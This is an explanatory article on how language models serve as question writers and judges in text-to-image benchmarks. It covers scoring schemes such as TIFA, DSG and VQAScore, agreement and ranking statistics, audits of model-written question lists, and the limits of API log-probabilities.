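# Reliability of large language models as judges and question writers in image-generation evaluation

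## What a language model does in an image-generation benchmark

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a text prompt. A benchmark for image generators is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the pictures. The score usually measures whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. People can check this well enough, but checking thousands of pictures for each new generator is slow and expensive, so benchmark designers have passed most of this work to other models. A language model, called the question writer, turns each prompt into questions. A second model, called the judge, accepts both images and text and answers the questions about the picture. The judge's task is usually called visual question answering, or VQA.

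A score from such a benchmark depends on both the generator and the models used to evaluate it. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers using GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, usually claim gains of only 2–3% over the previous best generator. A judge that errs slightly more often on one generator's pictures than on another's can produce a gap of that size by itself.

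### One prompt, from text to score

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors". The image generator makes a picture from the prompt. The question writer sees only the text. It breaks the prompt into atoms, the smallest facts that can be checked separately (one object, attribute, count or relation), and writes a question for each. Six questions cover this prompt, and the expected answer to each is yes. The table gives the answers a judge might return for two hypothetical pictures.

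| Question | Picture A: blue motorcycle, freshly painted doors | Picture B: blue bicycle, paint-chipped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a motorcycle? | yes | no |
| Is the motorcycle blue? | yes | yes |
| Is the motorcycle parked? | yes | yes |
| Are there doors? | yes | yes |
| Is the paint on the doors chipped? | no | yes |
| Is the motorcycle next to the doors? | yes | yes |

Five of the six answers match in each column, so each picture scores 5/6, or 0.83. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, defined this score. For a picture with N questions,

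TIFA score = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

where aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, âᵢ is the judge's answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ. A generator's score on the whole benchmark is the average over its pictures.

In the original TIFA pipeline, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of each prompt, sorts them into twelve categories such as colour or counting, and writes two questions about each element, all in one pass. One question has the answer "yes" and the other has the element itself as the answer. A text-only model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and the pipeline drops the questions where its answer differs from GPT-3's. The released benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about six per prompt.

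Picture B's score of 0.83 looks too generous, since the picture contains no motorcycle. The problem is that the judge answered "yes" to a question about the missing motorcycle's colour, a kind of answer that Cho and colleagues found to be common. To fix this, they record which questions depend on which, and skip "is the motorcycle blue?" once the judge has found no motorcycle. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) applies a similar rule but scores the dependent questions as 0, which would lower picture B's score to 2/6, or 0.33. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether pictures get facts about the world right, is stricter still. In its section on single facts, a picture passes only if every required question passes, so both pictures would score 0. The judge's answers for the bicycle are identical in all three cases, and the scores differ only because of the arithmetic.

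Some earlier benchmarks relied on CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between embeddings (numerical summaries) of the prompt and the picture. CLIP, the model that produces the embeddings, is poor at counting and at matching attributes to objects. Other benchmarks relied on object detectors, which can check objects, counts, colours and positions but not activities, materials or weather. Detectors are also less reliable when a correct picture shows its objects from an unusual angle.

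### The jobs and the errors that enter with them

A language model can do several tasks in this process, and benchmarks often assign these tasks to different models. In *OneIG-Bench*, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answers them.

One job is writing the prompts. *OneIG-Bench* uses a language model to rewrite prompts, many of them from real users, to control their length. Yu and colleagues use one to draft test cases, which people then screen. A model may write a prompt that can't be checked against a picture. Kamath and colleagues cite a model-written prompt from an older benchmark that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate", and it is hard to say what a judge should look for. They instead fill templates with random words, which produces odd but clear prompts. They use GPT-4o to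 expand those prompts for some generators, but the evaluation still compares the picture with the original prompt, so the generator is penalized if the expansion loses a detail.

Extracting phrases means deciding which parts of the prompt to check, and the typical error is leaving one out. If the language model leaves out "paint-chipped", no question will mention it, and a generator that draws doors with intact paint loses no points. The size of each phrase also matters, because a benchmark that checks the noun chunk "a blue motorcycle" as a whole cannot distinguish a red motorcycle from an empty street.

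The question writer then turns the phrases into questions, and can repeat a fact, invent one or combine two in a single question. Kamath and colleagues don't need a question writer because they generate questions from the same templates as the prompts. This works only for benchmarks with templated prompts, so it can't be used with prompts typed by real users.

The judge answers the questions, and its errors are about the picture, such as taking a bicycle for a motorcycle or counting four dogs as three. *OneIG-Bench* also has its judge copy out any writing in a picture. A program then compares the copy with the text the prompt asked for, so a letter the judge misreads counts as the generator's spelling mistake. To find out how often the judge was at fault, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the TIFA questions on 126 pictures. With their default judge, mPLUG, fewer than a quarter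 of the wrong answers came from the judge, and the rest came from real faults in the pictures. The generators of that time made many mistakes, though. As generators improve, the judge's share of the wrong answers will grow unless the judge improves at the same pace.

Finally, a judge can supply a probability instead of an answer. VQAScore, for example, is the probability the judge gives to "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the whole prompt. Errors in the judge's confidence then affect the score. A judge might give 0.95 to one generator's correct picture and 0.70 to another's for reasons unrelated to the prompt, which lowers the second generator's average even though a yes-or-no answer would have been right both times.

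Unlike the judge's errors, errors in the prompts and questions stay the same each time the benchmark is used. Hu and colleagues released their questions with the benchmark, so everyone who uses it scores against the same list. (They also warned that anyone building a new benchmark with GPT-3 might get different questions if OpenAI changed the model, so they released an open-weight model for writing questions.) Using the same list for every generator doesn't make the comparison fair if the list has gaps. If it leaves out how many objects each prompt asks for, a generator that gets the number wrong will score too high, and rescoring with the same list won't reveal the omission.

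### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if scoring the same pictures again, or giving them to another judge, produces the same result. It is valid if its answers agree with what people see in the pictures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. It links low reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and low validity to systematic error, which pushes them in one direction.

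Rerunning a judge cannot expose its systematic errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. The equivalent in an image benchmark is a judge that answers "yes" to everything and so gives the same scores on every rerun. Agreement between two different judges is somewhat better evidence, but if both models miscount small objects in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

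Papers define reliability differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats it as a broad property that includes accuracy against reference labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates consistency from agreement with people. It first checks whether the judge is consistent, which needs no human labels, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. For image benchmarks the narrower usage seems more helpful, because a human study costs far more than a rerun and readers ought to know which one a paper has done.

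Validity also depends on how the score is used. Cho and colleagues scored three image generators with PaLI, a Google model, as the judge, and had people answer the same questions. PaLI gave the generators 83.9%, 83.4% and 80.5%, while people gave them 66.2%, 63.1% and 59.1%. PaLI ranked the generators in the same order as people did, but its scores were about 20 points too high. It might be good enough for choosing between generators, though two rankings of three generators would match by chance one time in six. It would badly understate how often generators still fail.

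### Statistics for agreement and ranking

**Raw agreement** is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) reports that its detector-based scoring agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Since people also disagree with each other, the method's score should be compared with 88% rather than 100%, which leaves it five percentage points short instead of 17.

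Raw agreement is easy to inflate when one answer dominates. Suppose people find 90 of 100 pictures correct. A judge that always answers "yes" agrees with them 90% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if two raters each kept their own proportion of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. For the judge that always answers "yes", both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In *KnowVis*, the judge (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) matched human labels on 94.5% of individual questions, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 69%. Despite the high overall agreement, the judge missed about a fifth of the failures that people had marked.

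**Krippendorff's alpha** also measures agreement among raters. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with graded as well as yes-or-no ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Suppose three people answer four questions. They all say yes to two and no to one, and on the last, two say yes and one says no. Each question has three pairs of answers, so there are twelve pairs, and two of them (16.7%) disagree. There are eight yeses and four noes in total, and if all twelve answers were paired without regard to the question, 48.5% of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.485, or about 0.66.

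Papers mostly report alpha for their human annotators, where it indicates how reliable the human reference is. Hu and colleagues found 0.67 when people rated the match between picture and prompt from 1 to 5, and 0.88 when people answered the separate questions. Yu and colleagues found 0.77 among five annotators of their questions. A judge cannot match all the annotators when they disagree this much about the right answer.

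Rankings need other measures. **Kendall's tau** looks at every pair of generators and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Yu and colleagues corrected their judge's errors on 50 pictures from five generators and ranked the generators again, and the second and third changed places. Five generators make ten pairs. Nine kept their order and one reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. **Spearman's rho** looks at how far each generator moved, squaring the distances:

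ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two adjacent generators in a ranking of five swap places, rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, while tau is 0.8. A tau from one paper is therefore not comparable with a rho from another.

The correlation with human ratings also depends on what is being ranked. Hu and colleagues ranked 800 single pictures, and TIFA reached a rho of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Rankings of whole generators tend to give much higher values, because averaging over hundreds of pictures cancels many of the judge's random errors. A judge can therefore reach a rho of 0.9 over ten generators and still often be wrong about individual pictures.

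**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares a graded score with a yes-or-no human label. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct pictures score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct picture scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. On *GenEval 2*, Kamath and colleagues compared scoring methods that all used Qwen3-VL as the judge, and they report values between 91.6% and 94.5%.

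Like tau and rho, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, and the PaLI judge whose scores were 20 points too high would still have a perfect tau and rho for its ranking of the three generators.

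## Audits of the questions and phrases that language models write

A list of questions can be checked against its prompts without generating any images. Several groups have checked lists written by language models, but they looked for different faults, and a list that does very well on one check can do badly on another.

### How GPT-3 writes the TIFA questions

Hu and colleagues give GPT-3 fifteen examples worked by hand, followed by the new prompt. For "A photo of three dogs", GPT-3 picks out the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs". Its two questions about "three" are "are there three dogs?", with the choices yes and no, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. Hu and colleagues wanted the second wording to make the score depend less on how a question is phrased.

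UnifiedQA, the text-only model that filters the questions, answers each one twice, once in free form and once by picking from the choices. A question passes the filter only if the picked choice equals GPT-3's answer and the free-form answer has a word-overlap score (F1) above 0.7 with GPT-3's answer. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". UnifiedQA's free-form answer can't match both, so at most one of the two questions can pass the filter.

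Hu and colleagues then had people read 1,000 of the question-answer pairs that passed the filter. The readers rejected seven (0.7%), for instance because none of the choices was correct. That error rate is very low, but the filter and the readers both checked one question at a time, so they would not catch two questions about the same fact or a fact with no question.

### Four requirements and three steps

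Cho and colleagues set requirements for the list of questions as a whole. Their method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired them to break a prompt into simple propositions.

On their account, a good list of questions has four properties. Each question is atomic, meaning that it covers one fact, whereas "is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two. The list covers everything in the prompt and adds nothing to it. Its questions are unique, so it would not contain both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" The dependencies it records between questions are valid.

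A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in the main version) builds the list in three steps:

1. It turns the prompt into tuples, which are short records of single facts. An object gives a tuple with one item, such as (motorcycle). An attribute gives two, such as (motorcycle, blue), and a relation gives three, such as (next to, motorcycle, doors).
2. It rewrites each tuple as a yes-or-no question.
3. It notes which tuples each tuple depends on. The colour depends on the motorcycle, and the relation depends on both the motorcycle and the doors.

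Cho and colleagues also tried doing all of this in one pass, as TIFA does, but three separate steps worked better because each step had room for more than 20 worked examples instead of fewer than ten.

When Cho and colleagues ignored the dependencies, PaLI's answers about the pictures matched people's on 65.2% of questions. When they counted every dependent question as a "no" after a failed parent question, the match rose to 73.8%. The scores of whole pictures hardly improved, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.570 without the dependencies and 0.571 with them. The dependencies are therefore much more important for finding out what a generator gets wrong than for ranking pictures.

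### How a faulty list changes the score

For example, the prompt "three striped cats sleeping" contains four facts: there are cats, there are three of them, they have stripes, and they are asleep. Picture A shows four striped cats asleep. Picture B shows three plain grey cats asleep. Each picture gets three of the four facts right. The table shows their scores under different lists, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

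| Question list | Picture A (wrong number) | Picture B (no stripes) |
|---|---|---|
| One question per fact | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| The same, plus "what animal is this?" | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| The same four, plus a second question about the number | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| No question about the number | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| "Are there three striped cats?" and "are the cats asleep?" | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |

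Duplicating an easy question inflates both pictures' scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged but hides some of the generators' failures. Duplicating a question that one picture fails opens a 20-point gap between two equally good pictures. Leaving out the question about number gives picture A a perfect score and a 33-point lead. The merged question lowers both scores equally and makes it unclear what went wrong.

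Duplicates don't change the score if every fact has the same number of them. With two questions about each fact, both pictures would score 6/8, which is still 75%. TIFA starts out this way because GPT-3 writes questions in pairs, but the filter removes one question from many of the pairs. The finished benchmark has 17,226 yes-or-no questions and 8,603 multiple-choice questions, so if each element has one yes-or-no question, at most about half of the elements kept both. Those elements count double, and whether an element kept both questions depends on how well UnifiedQA's answers matched GPT-3's, not on how much the element matters in the picture.

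### What the experts found

To audit the lists, Cho and colleagues sampled 30 from a set of 160 TIFA prompts and had experts check the questions. They compared DSG with TIFA and VQ²A, an older question generator. They also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, to look for duplicates in the lists for all 160 prompts.

| Share of questions that are | TIFA | VQ²A | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
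| atomic (experts, 30 prompts) | 78.5% | 3.9% | 96.5% |
| unique (experts, 30 prompts) | 65.4% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| unique (GPT-3.5, 160 prompts) | 73.4% | 79.8% | 90.5% |

VQ²A's atomicity is so low because it wrote questions like "A human is right to what?" If several things are beside the person, this question has several correct answers, so a judge can give a true answer and still be marked wrong.

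Most of the duplicates behind TIFA's 65.4% for uniqueness probably come from Hu and colleagues' decision to ask about each element in two ways, rather than from accidental repetition by GPT-3. If every multiple-choice question in TIFA repeated a yes-or-no question and there were no other duplicates, 17,226 of the 25,829 questions, or 66.7%, would be unique, which is close to what the experts found. The duplicates still distort TIFA's score when they are spread unevenly.

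Readers who checked this benchmark's questions one at a time rejected only seven of 1,000, but about a third of the questions were redundant with others in the set.

To measure coverage, Cho and colleagues compared DSG's questions with tuples that experts had written for the same prompts. On the 30 prompts, the questions covered 100% of the experts' tuples (recall), and 92.2% of the questions matched one of those tuples (precision). Many of the mismatches were matters of judgment. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", DSG asked whether the purses were on the table, which the experts had taken as implied. Others were harder to defend. For a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure", DSG asked whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes, which no picture can show.

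Cho and colleagues reported recall only for their own method, so their audit does not show how many facts TIFA leaves out. An omission can distort a score more than a duplicate can.

The 30 prompts were also fairly easy. The full DSG benchmark has 1,060 prompts, including whole paragraphs and strings of keywords from people who use image generators. Such prompts lead to questions like "is the cyberpunk city highly detailed?", which are atomic, unique and faithful to the prompt, but people disagree about the answers. A list of questions can therefore meet all four requirements and still be of little use if the prompt is vague. PaLI's answers matched people's on 87.9% of questions for the TIFA prompts but on only 47.6% for prompts from real users.

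Cho and colleagues scored the same pictures with each list of questions and found that better lists mostly produced scores that correlated more strongly with human ratings from 1 to 5. With PaLI as the judge, Spearman's rho was 0.571 for DSG's questions, 0.431 for TIFA's and 0.207 for VQ²A's. With mPLUG it was 0.463, 0.352 and 0.212. But with a third judge, InstructBLIP, it was slightly higher for TIFA than for DSG, at 0.460 against 0.442. The benefit of a cleaner list seems to depend on which judge answers the questions.

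### A language model as the auditor

The experts' judgments showed a 32-point gap in uniqueness between TIFA and DSG, while GPT-3.5's showed a 17-point gap. Both ranked the three methods in the same order, so GPT-3.5 would have been good enough for choosing between them, but it would have understated DSG's advantage over TIFA by nearly half.

Sampling error may explain part of the difference. At TIFA's average of about six questions per prompt, 30 prompts contain roughly 190 questions, and a share of 65% measured on so few could easily be off by seven points. That could explain most of TIFA's rise from 65.4% to 73.4%. It explains DSG's fall from 97.5% to 90.5% less convincingly, because a share so close to 100% varies much less from sample to sample.

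GPT-3.5's own mistakes probably account for the rest. For "A chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA generated both "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" These questions are duplicates but share almost no words. GPT-3.5 missed the duplication and scored the list's uniqueness at 0.8, while people scored it at 0.6. For "an ostrich standing on a couch", DSG generated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" These are separate facts, since an ostrich can sit on a couch, but GPT-3.5 treated them as duplicates and lowered the list's score from 1.0 to 0.75. It therefore rated the DSG list below the TIFA list, even though only the TIFA list contained a duplicate.

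Missing real duplicates and wrongly flagging other questions both make the scores of good and bad lists more similar. If the share of duplicates is the same in the 30 prompts as in the 160, the results for TIFA and DSG fit an auditor that catches about 61% of real duplicates and wrongly flags about 8% of the other questions. With those rates, VQ²A should have scored about 86%, but GPT-3.5 gave it 80%. So the error rates probably vary with how a method words its questions, and one correction can't fix all the results.

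The auditor may also share the question writer's blind spots. A model that doesn't recognize two questions as the same when it writes them may not do so when it reads them either. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the same developer, and any leniency towards TIFA would be indistinguishable from ordinary error in these figures. Cho and colleagues didn't use GPT-3.5 for atomicity, because they found that language models could not yet judge it reliably. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, and one might well come close to the experts, but someone would still have to check a sample by hand to find out.

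### Noun chunks from a parser

A benchmark can also take phrases directly from the prompt instead of using a question writer. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) does this to test attribute binding, which means putting each colour, shape or texture on the right object. It splits "a green bench and a red car" into its two noun chunks, asks BLIP, an open-weight model, "a green bench?" and "a red car?" separately, and multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the picture scores 0.72. The benchmark is still in use, and *CCG Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a new way to control image generators, calls it standard for this kind of test.

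A grammatical parser can find such chunks automatically by working out which words in a sentence belong together, such as "green" with "bench" and "red" with "car". *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) uses spaCy, a free parsing library, to match objects with their attributes in this way, though it does so to generate images rather than score them.

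A parser has clear advantages over a language model, because the same version gives the same chunks every time and it cannot invent an object, since every chunk is a piece of the prompt. Multiplying the probabilities also makes easy extra phrases almost harmless. For example, "A room with blue curtains and a yellow chair" yields the chunk "a room", which nearly any indoor picture will pass. This would raise the score if the probabilities were averaged, but multiplying them only changes the score by a factor of about 0.99.

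However, noun chunks leave out much of a prompt's meaning. "A blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors" gives "a blue motorcycle" and "paint-chipped doors" but loses "parked" and "by", so an image of a blue motorcycle racing past the doors at a distance would get full marks. Attributes can also be lost, since a parser returns "a green bench" as one chunk but returns only "the bench" from "the bench is green".

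Huang and colleagues limit this problem in two ways. They score positions and counts with an object detector, and actions and complex scenes with a multimodal language model. For each type of attribute, 800 of their 1,000 prompts also follow the same pattern as "a green bench and a red car", which a parser can hardly get wrong. The method would be much less reliable with the prompts that people type into image generators. One in the DSG benchmark begins "furry caterpillar, pupa, screaming evil face, demon, fangs, red hands, horror". A parser would treat "horror" as an ordinary noun, and the judge would have to look for a "horror" in the picture.

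### Phrases from a language model

A language model can extract words like "parked" and "by" from a prompt as easily as the nouns, but it can also leave things out or make them up. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, separated extraction from judging. A model first extracted the objects, attributes and relations from a prompt and wrote questions about them. Then a model answered the questions about the picture and gave scores from 0 to 10.

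MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open-weight model, judged about as well as GPT-4o when it was given GPT-4o's extraction. When it did the extraction itself, its scores agreed much less with people's. It sometimes refused the task, left out content or repeated itself. For "A white kitchen sink filled with dishes and eating utensils", it listed salt, pepper, herbs, spices and a brown wooden egg bowl, none of which the prompt mentions. It then kept listing spoons of unspecified type and colour.

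Tu and colleagues show this comparison only as a bar chart, but a test with GPT-4o suggests how much extraction matters. On 150 examples, the full procedure reached a Spearman's rho of 0.505 with human scores. Rho fell to 0.332 when GPT-4o wrote its questions straight from the prompt, without first listing the facts. Some of the drop may have come from the scoring, because without a list of facts, GPT-4o also had to score the answers against the raw prompt.

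Training removed most of the open model's disadvantage. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o evaluate about 14,000 pictures and trained MiniCPM-V-2.6 on the results. The trained model did every step itself and reached a rho of 0.580 with the average human score, compared with 0.557 for GPT-4o. The lead is narrow, and GPT-4o still agreed more closely with one of the three human raters. In the conference version of the paper, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that a second open-weight model, InternVL2-8B, reached 0.530 after the same training. Models trained this way also learn GPT-4o's tendencies, so they will probably overlook any kind of detail that GPT-4o regularly overlooks.

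Open-weight models have since become much better judges. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL reached an AUROC of 91.6% with TIFA's scoring method, compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o. But Qwen3-VL only answered questions in those tests and did not do the extraction, which MiniCPM-V-2.6 had failed at.

### The audit of the MDMR-Bench checklists

Newer models write much longer lists. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests generators that combine several reference pictures, for instance by putting the jacket from one photo on the person in another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a checklist from the instruction and the reference pictures, with about 30 questions on average. Its five parts cover following the instruction, consistency with the references, composition, avoiding unrequested changes, and image quality.

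Five auditors with PhD-level training read 2,962 of these questions, from 100 test cases, and marked 37 (1.25%) as invalid, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to answer. The rate was similar in all five parts, from 0.85% for image quality to 1.54% for unrequested changes. Zheng and colleagues did the benchmark's annotation internally, so the auditors may not have been independent of the project. Still, Gemini did much better than MiniCPM-V-2.6 did with the spoons, even though Gemini had to understand several pictures as well as a text.

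The auditors marked invalid questions but did not look for missing ones. In the example of the sleeping cats, the list with no question about the number would have an error rate of 0% in this audit, even though a picture with one cat too many would get a perfect score. To find omissions, the auditors would have had to write down the requirements of each case before they saw Gemini's checklist, then check which ones it lacked. Cho and colleagues measured recall in much this way, but they used short prompts, which have perhaps six or eight facts each. A case with four reference pictures has far more details that a generator could get wrong, and people may not agree on which of them belong on the list.

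The audit did not cover duplicates or atomicity either, and the checklists can't score perfectly on those. Zheng and colleagues told Gemini to give each question a single criterion and to avoid redundancy, but they also required the first two questions in each part to sum up the whole part. These broad questions are bound to overlap with the detailed ones. The paper describes the broad and detailed questions as two groups of equal weight, so in a part with two broad questions and six detailed ones, each broad question would count three times as much as a detailed one. This may be a sensible way to balance the overall impression against the details, but a single serious mistake can lower a picture's score in both groups.

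Zheng and colleagues also report scores with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 answers the same questions that Gemini wrote, so any gap in the questions affects both sets of scores.

### Questions from templates

A benchmark can rule out omissions by creating the prompt and its questions together, as Kamath and colleagues do with the templates of *GenEval 2*. Each slot that they fill, whether with a number, an attribute, an object or a relation, also becomes a question. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms and gets seven questions:

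- Are there any bicycles in the image?
- How many bicycles are in the image?
- What color are the bicycles?
- Are the bicycles in front of the cows?
- Are there any cows in the image?
- How many cows are in the image?
- Are the cows plastic?

Each atom has exactly one question, so no atom is skipped or counted twice. A poorly worded template would affect every prompt that uses it, but a person can read all the templates because there are few of them.

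Kamath and colleagues argue that question lists from language models leave gaps when prompts combine many facts. This is plausible, since *GenEval 2* has prompts with up to ten atoms, but they don't report how many facts such lists missed. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, agrees with people better than TIFA does, but it also replaces yes-or-no answers with probabilities, so the improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone.

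The templates also have no rule for dependencies. If a picture contains no bicycles, the judge must still give their colour, and the answer "white" earns the picture some credit.

The main drawback is the narrow range of scenes the prompts can describe. *GenEval 2* has a vocabulary of 73 entries (40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and six numbers), while the TIFA questions cover 4,550 different elements. Its only actions are chasing, playing with and jumping over, and it doesn't cover weather, lighting, artistic styles or writing within the image. The random combinations also produce scenes that few people would ever ask for, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". These are useful for testing whether a generator can follow an unfamiliar instruction, since it can't rely on having seen many similar pictures. They give much less idea of how it would handle a request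 for a rainy street at dusk with a café sign in the background.

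## Yes-or-no probabilities used as scores

TIFA counts every "yes" from the judge as 1, whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided. Using the probability of "yes" as the score keeps that difference, but the score then also depends on how confident the judge tends to be.

### Computing VQAScore

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore as an alternative to lists of questions. It puts the whole prompt into one question:

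VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token t with logit z,

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

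where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logit is 6 for "Yes", 4 for "No" and far lower for everything else. Then P("Yes") = e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88. The judge's verdict is "yes", which a hard count would record as 1, while VQAScore records 0.88.

The probability is useful because judges often answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, did this on 80% of such questions on Winoground. Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a method passes only if it matches both pictures and both captions correctly. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts must get all four answers right, but a judge scored by probability can answer "yes" all four times and still pass if it gives the correct pairs a higher probability than the wrong ones, such as 0.95 against 0.80.

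CLIP-FlanT5, a judge that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, passed 15.3% of the items when scored by its verdicts and 46.0% when scored by its probabilities, using the same question both times. Guessing would pass 16.7%. The test shows that probabilities help rank pictures, but 0.80 is still a very high score for a wrong pair, and the test provides little evidence about whether that value is sensible.

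VQAScore also depends on how it is coded. Lin and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer, including the token that marks its end. Their pseudocode instead averages the log-probabilities, which gives the geometric mean. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.64 and the end token is certain, the product is 0.64 but the pseudocode returns √0.64 = 0.80. The order of the pictures hardly changes, so a test like Winoground would not reveal the difference, but two benchmarks could report very different VQAScores for the same pictures and judge.

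The wording of the question matters more for some judges than for others. Lin and colleagues tried 16 versions of the question on Winoground. CLIP-FlanT5 passed between 40.8% and 46.5% of the items, depending on the wording, while LLaVA-1.5 passed between 18.2% and 35.0%. Benchmark developers therefore need to publish the exact question along with the name of the judge.

### What a closed API returns

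Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can read all of its logits, but a closed API returns only what its provider chooses to offer. In 2024, Lin and colleagues could not compute VQAScore with OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision because its API did not return the probabilities of its answers.

APIs that offer these probabilities return them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A value of −0.105 means a probability of 0.90, and −2.303 means 0.10. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists log-probabilities as an output that a program must request. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.4, supported them only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow.

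Log-probabilities would be less useful with a reasoning model. If the judge first writes "I count three bicycles, but the prompt asks for four", the next word will almost certainly be "No", even if the bicycles were hard to count. The probability of that word then measures how well it follows from the reasoning and no longer reflects uncertainty about the image.

Google's support for token probabilities has changed. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, wrote that Gemini did not offer them. According to the documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications with language models, an option now returns between 1 and 20 candidate tokens from Google's models, but the token the model chose may not be the most likely one. A program therefore has to look up the probability of "Yes" in the list of candidates rather than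 read the probability of the chosen token, which will sometimes be "No".

Closed APIs also limit how many alternative tokens they return. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five for each position in the answer, and the later documentation of its Java client, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, refers to the top 20. If "Yes" is not on the list, its exact probability is unknown. It can be at most 1/21 (4.8%) with a list of 20, since 20 other tokens are at least as likely, and at most 1/6 (16.7%) with a list of five. Recording a missing "Yes" as 0 is usually harmless for an ordinary average, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

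Next, the benchmark has to decide which tokens count as "yes". To a language model, "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space are different tokens, and each has its own probability. Suppose a judge's first token has these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "yes" | 0.12 |
| " Yes" | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| "The" | 0.10 |

In this example, the same answer from the same judge gives scores up to 0.27 apart, depending on how the benchmark calculates them. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.60, while adding up the three spellings of "yes" gives 0.78. A benchmark can also renormalise by dividing that sum by the total probability of "yes" and "no" answers, which gives 0.78/0.90, or 0.87.

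Meta's official code for the *GenEval2* benchmark adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", " yes" and " Yes" and does not renormalise. For counting questions, it accepts both words and digits, such as "four" and "4". It reads only the first token, so any probability that the judge will begin with something like "The image shows" lowers the picture's score. Thelwall and Yang also warn that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment. The code reduces this risk by asking for a one-word answer.

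Renormalising makes little difference when almost all the probability is on "yes" and "no". If the two always added up to 1, ranking pictures by a high P("Yes") or by a low P("No") would give the same order. On Winoground, Lin and colleagues found nearly the same pass rate for CLIP-FlanT5 either way (46.0% and 46.3%). When they asked for "true or false" instead, the rates were 29.8% with P("True") and 42.5% with P("False"). Some of the probability that would have gone to "True" had likely gone to other tokens.

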